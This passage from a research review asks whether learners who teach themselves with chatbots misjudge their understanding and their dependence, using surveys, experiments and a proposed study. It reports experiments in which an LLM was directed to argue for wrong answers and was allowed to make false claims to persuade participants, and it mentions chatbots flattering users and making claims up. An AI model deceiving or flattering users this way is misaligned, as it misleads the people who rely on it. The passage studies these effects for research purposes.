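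When everyone planned a final event without advice, people who had seen GPT-4's advice for earlier events were no more confident than those who had not. Two events may be too few to change people's opinions of their own abilities, but this experiment gives no sign that they mistook GPT-4's skill for their own once the advice was gone. People who saw the advice were more likely to overlook steps it left out. They included 18% of those steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who did not see the advice.

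### The illusion of understanding

People may be overconfident because they mistake a clear explanation for their own understanding. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) connects this with older psychological research. Bjork and Bjork distinguish retrieval strength, how easily something comes to mind now, from storage strength, how firmly a person has learned it. A minute after reading how VLOOKUP works, a learner can easily recall the explanation and may expect to remember it next month. Koriat and Bjork found that people are especially overconfident about material that feels fluent. Chatbots produce fluent explanations on request, so learners may often experience this feeling of fluency.

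Some experiments with LLMs fit this account. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, cites a study of 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues. Longer explanations made people more confident in an LLM's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that long explanations also raise people's confidence in their own understanding. That is plausible, but the experiment measured people's confidence in the LLM, not in their own understanding.

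Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, measured understanding more directly. They assigned 85 participants at European universities to use either a standard chatbot or one of three versions designed to make people think harder. Participants had to understand an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. Those with the standard chatbot learned least but still felt they understood a lot. Those with a version that gave guided hints learned most. Those with a version called future-self explanations judged their own understanding most accurately, though they found the work more demanding.

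This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot's design affects whether people know what they have learned. But only about 21 people used each version, and every participant had a chatbot, so a well-written textbook chapter might have given people the same false sense of understanding.

Another explanation is that people give themselves credit for what the tool can do. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated their own knowledge more highly after searching the internet, apparently because they confused what they had found with what they knew. Koch describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed. This effect continued after the AI was gone, unlike the effect in the event-planning experiment.

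A learner might have only one of these problems. If Nora mistakes a clear explanation for understanding, she should find out as soon as she closes the chat and tries to explain VLOOKUP to someone else. If she thinks the finished accounts are her own work, she might never try to do them without the chatbot, because she has no reason to doubt that she can.

### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The gap between how much people feel they have learned and how they do on tests could be described as the Dunning-Kruger effect, though psychologists still disagree about how to measure and interpret that effect. In 1999, Kruger and Dunning found that people whose test results were in the bottom quarter thought, on average, that they had done better than 62% of people, about 50 percentage points too high. The best performers slightly underestimated how they compared with others. Kruger and Dunning argued that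 people need much the same skill to do a task well as to recognise whether they have done it well.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* applies this to learning with AI and concludes that the students least able to learn effectively are the most confident in their methods. This is a stronger claim than the 1999 result, in which the weakest performers overestimated themselves the most but did not rate themselves the highest.

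Koch argues that the Dunning-Kruger effect is a poor description of what happens when people use AI. If AI simply strengthened the effect, weak performers would overestimate themselves even more than strong ones do. In the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by similar amounts whether they had done well or badly. Koch proposes the term "metacognitive decoupling" for a different pattern, with these parts:

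- The quality of people's output improves much more than their understanding.
- People raise their opinion of themselves in line with the output.
- Their confidence therefore matches their real competence less well, or at least no better.

Koch is right that the results do not look like a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect. But similar overestimates at every skill level do not show that people have lost their sense of how well they did. Suppose a weak participant scores 11 and expects 15, while a strong one scores 15 and expects 19. Both overestimate by 4 points, but the strong participant still expects to do better, and the gap between their estimates matches the gap between their scores. Koch's diagram of decoupling instead shows people at all skill levels giving themselves nearly the same rating. Unless their scores were also nearly the same, the weakest would overestimate themselves most,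 which is the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

The Turkish experiment allows a rough test of whether students judge themselves by the work they produce with a chatbot. GPT Base improved students' practice scores by about half a standard deviation, but did not raise their ratings of their learning or exam performance. GPT Tutor improved practice scores by more than one and a quarter standard deviations, but raised ratings of exam performance by only 0.13. So the students did not judge themselves mainly by their work with the chatbot, possibly because they realised that the answers were not really theirs.

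They had also just taken an exam alone, which gave them other evidence to judge by. Koch expects decoupling to be weaker when people have such independent feedback. The undergraduates who judged AI's effect well had likewise taken unaided tests before giving their estimates, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' participants answered only with ChatGPT. Everyday learners rarely take unaided tests, so they may be more prone to overconfidence than students, though these experiments did not compare the two.

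### Misjudging oneself without a chatbot

People misjudged their learning long before chatbots, and sometimes underestimated it. Bastani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which university physics students learned more from working through problems in class than from lectures, but felt they had learned less. The effort seems to have made them think they were doing badly. Nora might make the same mistake if she spent an evening struggling with a formula and concluded that she was no good at spreadsheets. No published trial seems to have shown that people who learn with a chatbot underestimate their learning in this way.

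Overconfident people sometimes rely less on AI. In a study of 249 people by He and colleagues, which Koch also reviews, those who overestimated their competence tended to ignore AI advice they should have accepted. The event planners who felt most confident also asked for advice less often. Overconfident learners may therefore accept fewer of a chatbot's errors and get more practice, but also miss corrections they need.

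Confidence can also become more accurate as it rises. *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025) tested a lesson on how to use LLMs for learning. Before the lesson, students rated their ability to do this at an average of 3.72 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to their performance (a correlation of −0.15, which could easily be due to chance). Afterwards, the average rose to 4.63, and students who rated themselves more highly tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.54). The reported significance levels imply that only about 20 students took part, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The ratings also did not cover what students could do without a chatbot.

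## Do learners underestimate their dependence?

Some learners probably depend on chatbots more than they realise, but existing research does not show that this is true of everyday learners in general. The argument that it is true has four steps:

1. Everyday learners report little dependence on chatbots.
2. Behaviour and unaided tests show substantial dependence.
3. The reports and the measurements concern the same thing, in the same kind of people.
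4. Therefore, everyday learners underestimate their dependence.

Terzimehić and colleagues come close to this argument when they contrast their respondents' answers with other research and suggest "a mismatch between perceived and actual reliance". The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true, but all three are open to objections, and the third is the weakest.

### What learners report

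The first premise rests mainly on the German survey, in which most learners rejected the idea that LLMs impede critical thinking. Answers vary widely with the question asked. Few American LLM users said their problem-solving had got worse, but a third had at some time felt too dependent, and half had felt lazy or felt they were taking too easy a shortcut. The last two figures could support a claim that everyday learners report a lot of dependence.

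A defender of the argument can narrow the premise to say that few everyday learners report lasting harm, which the surveys support fairly well. But the second premise then has to be about lasting harm too, and most of the unaided tests took place within minutes of practice, too soon to measure it.

### What behaviour and tests show

People in the American fraction trials solved fewer problems after losing the chatbot, and Turkish students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in exams. But other trials found no harm or even a gain, and a low score right after practice doesn't show a lasting effect.

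Some people also take very little from AI when they have already worked out their own answer. Shodunke and Olayemi (*Trust and Cognitive Shifts*, 2026) asked 21 engineering students in the United States open-ended questions, such as whether a statement can be true if nobody can prove it. After answering, the students saw a response from the AI tool they trusted most and could revise their own. They revised their answers in only two of 45 cases.

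That is weak evidence of independence, because rewriting a paragraph for an online survey takes effort and brings little reward. The students had also written their own answers before they saw the AI's, and a student who is stuck can't do that.

Shodunke and Olayemi's study is unusual in having both self-reports and behaviour from the same people. They report that students' ratings of the AI's influence did not consistently match their revisions, but two revisions are too few to establish a mismatch. They measured influence by how much closer a student's wording moved to the AI's, so a student who took an idea and put it in their own words could have looked independent. A student who called the AI influential but changed nothing might also have been right, if the AI's response had made them surer of their answer.

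The second premise can hold even if some learners are not dependent and some trials find no harm. Pupils in the Chinese county who had started using AI scored lower in exams for months afterwards, and in several studies the people who asked for complete answers did worst. It is reasonable to believe that a substantial minority of learners do worse without a chatbot than they would if they had practised differently. The size of that minority among people who teach themselves is unknown.

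### Different people and different questions

The learners' opinions come largely from adults in Germany, many of them learning about a hobby. The test results come from Turkish and Chinese pupils, American online workers and programmers, most of whom were doing tasks set by someone else. The learners were also giving their view of whether LLMs hinder independent problem-solving, not predicting how many fraction problems they would solve in the next five minutes.

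Comparing one group's self-reports with another group's test results can make learners seem to underestimate their dependence even when their reports are accurate. Suppose that 10% of the learners in a survey depend on chatbots, and everyone surveyed correctly reports whether they do. Researchers then test pupils at a school where 50% are dependent. Together, the two studies seem to show that learners underestimate their dependence by 40 percentage points.

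The definitions cause a similar problem, because a learner can over-rely on a chatbot once without being dependent on it in a lasting way. On the day she pasted in a faulty formula, Nora, the choir treasurer, could still have correctly said that she wasn't dependent on chatbots.

To find out whether people underestimate their dependence, researchers have to compare each person's belief with that same person's ability. They can't do this with two averages from different groups, even if the people in those groups are similar. Similarity between people is a fair basis for generalising about a chatbot's effect on skill. If a chatbot weakens learning in American adults who practise fractions, it may well do the same to a German who is learning to fix a bicycle.

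A better reply is that some studies did question and test the same people. Students who used GPT Tutor rated their exam performance more highly but did no better, and people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT overestimated their scores. However, they were judging their test performance, not their dependence. The results make the conclusion more plausible, but they don't establish the third premise.

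### Why honest answers match tests poorly

Even if researchers gave the same learners a dependence scale and an unaided test, the two scores would probably correlate only weakly. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, report average correlations of 0 to 0.20 between questionnaires and behavioural tasks for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. Correlations this weak can occur without anyone deceiving themselves or the researchers.

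One cause is unreliable measurement. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Error includes lucky guesses, noise in the room and a participant's mood that day. It reduces the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

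Suppose that the true correlation between how dependent learners feel and how much worse they do without a chatbot is 0.6. The scale has a reliability of 0.8, but the test is short and has a reliability of only 0.4. The researchers would then expect to find a correlation of

0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.34

and might conclude that learners have little idea how dependent they are. If they made the test four times as long with similar questions, its reliability would rise to about 0.73 and the expected correlation to 0.46, although the learners would know themselves no better than before.

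Good experiments can be especially bad at measuring differences between people. Experimenters want everyone to respond in much the same way because that makes an effect easier to detect. In Dang and colleagues' example, nearly everyone is slower to name the colour of the word GREEN when it appears in red, so the size of the delay hardly distinguishes one person from another. Similarly, an experiment in which almost everyone accepts a chatbot's errors would be strong evidence that people accept them, but it could not show who accepts the most.

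Unreliability is only part of the explanation, since correcting for it does not always raise the correlation. Dang and colleagues point out that tasks tend to measure people's best performance in an unusual, highly structured situation, while questionnaires record how people say they usually behave. They cite research in which people with narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic traits described themselves as less empathetic but did no worse on reliable tests of empathy, because they could empathise but were not inclined to. Nora might likewise say that she depends on the chatbot, because she asks it for every formula, and then write the formulas herself when someone makes her try. Her answer would describe her habits well but predict her score poorly.

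The two kinds of measure also cover different periods. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* compares questionnaires, one of which covers the previous four weeks, with a task that takes a single session. A learner's reliance on a chatbot in one session may differ a good deal from her reliance over a month.

Questionnaires are sometimes a better measure than behaviour. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study at French schools in low-income areas, questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than a behavioural task did. But an unaided test has an advantage over many such tasks because it measures the skill directly. If Nora wants to know whether she can write formulas alone, the test is to write formulas alone.

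Research on other digital media gives an idea of how large the disagreement can be. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, found an average correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use, mostly of phones. If the logs had a reliability of 0.9 and the self-reports 0.7, the true correlation would be

0.38 / √(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.48

so measurement error of that size would explain only part of the disagreement. For scales of problematic use, which resemble the scales for AI dependence, the correlation with logged use was just 0.25. Some of that is to be expected, because a person can use a phone for hours without having a problem.

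A weak correlation doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate their use. Parry and colleagues also examined 49 comparisons of average self-reported use with average logged use. The self-reports were within 5% of the logs in three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. People report their media use inaccurately, but these results give no reason to assume that they underestimate it, let alone that they underestimate their dependence on chatbots.

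### Feeling in control

If some learners do underestimate their dependence, one reason may be a sense of autonomy, as Terzimehić and colleagues suggest. They draw on self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as important to motivation. A learner who decides when to open the chatbot and what to ask may feel in charge even when the chatbot does most of the learner's work.

If this explanation is right, people who choose to use a chatbot will underestimate their dependence more than people who use it just as much because a teacher or employer told them to. Terzimehić and colleagues did not test this. The event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues come closest to a test. In them, people's confidence matched the quality of their plans less well when they could choose whether to see AI advice. But the timing of the confidence ratings may explain that result, even if a feeling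 of control played no part.

A learner can also overestimate her skill while correctly believing that she controls her use of a chatbot. Nora can close the chatbot whenever she likes, but that doesn't mean she could do the accounts without it.

### Thinking that other people are worse

Terzimehić and colleagues also mention the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that media influence others more than themselves. It predicts that learners will rate others as more dependent than themselves.

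*I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a US survey of 1,004 people, found that respondents thought they were better than others at using ChatGPT critically, ethically and efficiently. How much better they thought they were depended on how much they thought they knew about ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew. This suggests overconfidence, since one would expect actual knowledge to matter if people were judging the difference accurately.

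However, people do not always assume that others use chatbots more than they do. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), participants guessed that about 42% of Americans used chatbots to write messages, an estimate the researchers considered too low. They thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues were even less likely to do so. At the University of Chicago, by contrast, far more students said the average student used AI than said they used it themselves.

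These findings don't refute the third-person effect, because they are about use and the effect is about influence. Someone might believe that few of their friends use chatbots but that those few can't cope without them. A harder problem is that a gap between how learners rate themselves and how they rate others doesn't show which rating is wrong. If learners on average rate their own dependence at 3 out of 10 and other people's at 6, and the true average is 3, they have judged their own dependence correctly and overestimated other people's.

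### Never finding out

Everyday learners may also misjudge their dependence because they never find out how well they would do without a chatbot. If so, their judgements should improve once they do. Two earlier results fit this prediction. Students, who often have to sit exams without a chatbot, report more dependence than everyday learners do. Undergraduates who had taken unaided tests also estimated AI's average effect on their scores fairly accurately. Both results could have other explanations, such as how often students use AI.

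In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

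People were told the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, which made people harder to persuade. The table shows how many switched to the LLM's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | LLM always right before | LLM right half the time | LLM always wrong before |
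| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (106 people) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third (97 people) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an LLM that had misled them. Without feedback, the LLM's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment assigned feedback at random, so it is good evidence that feedback caused people to adjust their reliance. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, reliance started high and fell when the LLM had been wrong half the time, which suggests that people trust an LLM until they have a reason not to.

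These conversations were unusual because the LLM was trying to persuade people and was allowed to lie. The experiments also test the missing-feedback explanation only indirectly. They measured whether people followed advice, but not whether people knew how dependent they were. Participants got feedback on the answers, but not on what they could do alone.

That difference matters when the chatbot is usually right. Nora already gets feedback on its answers, because her totals match the bank statement every month. This feedback gives her good reason to keep trusting the chatbot but doesn't show her whether she could write a formula herself. In the first experiment, people whose LLM was always right accepted its answer in 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. So feedback that stops learners from accepting errors might not make up for lost practice, or might even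 encourage them to hand over more of the work.

People can also notice a problem without acting on it. In the second experiment, participants with the always-wrong LLM afterwards rated its errors as more frequent than those with the always-right LLM did (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they had followed its advice just as readily. Jones and colleagues suggest that they may have been dimly aware that it was unreliable, or may have based their ratings on how often they had rejected its advice. If the first explanation is right, learners could show more awareness of a chatbot's errors in a survey than in their behaviour.

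Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility of a loop in which people who lose skills by relying on AI also become worse at judging how far to trust it. If this happens, outside feedback would matter most for learners who struggle to assess themselves.

### Warnings, usage displays and trying first

Software could give learners some of the information they lack. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that uses a second LLM to check a chatbot's replies and flag problems such as overconfidence, flattery and possibly made-up claims. In a two-week trial with 45 frequent chatbot users, nearly all said they had become more aware of potential harms from AI, but this did not necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour.

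People who have seen two weeks of warnings are likely to say they are more aware, so that result is not surprising. It also concerns awareness of the chatbot's faults, and a learner could know those faults well without knowing what she can do on her own.

The notes in the fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues were about the learner's own use of the assistant, and they did reduce requests for complete answers. Telling people about their own conduct may therefore work better than warning them about the chatbot. But the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure, since one group had a test within minutes and the other was going about ordinary life. Asking for fewer complete answers also doesn't show that people judge themselves more accurately.

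Two small studies come closer to measuring how learners judge themselves, though neither asked people how dependent they were. In one, students' ratings of their own skill at learning with LLMs began to match their performance after a lesson on the subject. In the other, Eleftheriou and colleagues compared four versions of a chatbot, and the version with future-self explanations led to the most accurate judgements people made of their own understanding.

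In theory, each kind of help should correct a different mistake. A display of how many questions Nora asked this week could correct her idea of how much she uses the chatbot, but not whether she needs it. If she sees the prompt "Could you have done this alone?", she can only guess again. She should learn more from a rule that she must attempt each formula before the chatbot will help, because she would see whether her attempts work. To test this, researchers could have learners predict their unaided scores before and after a few weeks with one of these features, and check whether their predictions improve more than those of learners without it.

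### A study that could settle the question

To find out whether learners underestimate their dependence, researchers would need to ask everyday learners how dependent they think they are, and then measure the same learners' dependence. Suppose researchers recruit 600 adults who want to teach themselves spreadsheets and randomly divide them into three groups of 200. Two groups may use chatbots however they like, and the third learns from manuals and videos. One of the chatbot groups also takes a short unaided test each month and sees the results. With the participants' permission, the researchers collect complete chat histories from every service they use.

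After three months, everyone who has used a chatbot fills in a dependence scale. They then forecast their scores on two 20-question tests of equal difficulty, one with the chatbot and one without, and take both in random order. The researchers calculate:

measured dependence = score with chatbot − score without it

perceived dependence = forecast with chatbot − forecast without it

underestimate = measured dependence − perceived dependence

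Nora and Omar, the learner who writes his own formulas but talks over every choice with a chatbot, might get these results.

| | Forecast with | Forecast without | Score with | Score without | Measured dependence | Perceived dependence | Underestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | 18 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 4 | +8 |
| Omar | 17 | 7 | 18 | 13 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

Nora greatly underestimates her dependence on the chatbot, while Omar overestimates his. Their errors average only +1.5, so the researchers would also have to report how widely the errors vary.

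The group with manuals and videos would take only the unaided test, after forecasting their scores on it. People are often overconfident about tests, and if all the groups overestimated their scores by about three questions, the chatbot would not be the cause. If individual forecast errors had a standard deviation of four questions, the study could estimate the difference between two groups to within about 0.8 of a question.

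If learners did much worse without the chatbot but forecast this correctly, they would be dependent and know it. If these learners also scored low on the dependence scale, the scale would be measuring something other than dependence. If the group that took monthly tests forecast their results better than the other chatbot group, that would support the missing-feedback explanation. The chat histories would show whether the people who most underestimated their dependence were the ones who asked for complete formulas. A second unaided test a month later would help distinguish lasting dependence from a poor result on one day.

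The study would still have weaknesses. People who agree to share every conversation may be unusually open or unusually careful, and knowing that a test is coming might make them practise more than usual. The researchers would also need to test the people who gave up on spreadsheets after two weeks, and those people may be hard to bring back.
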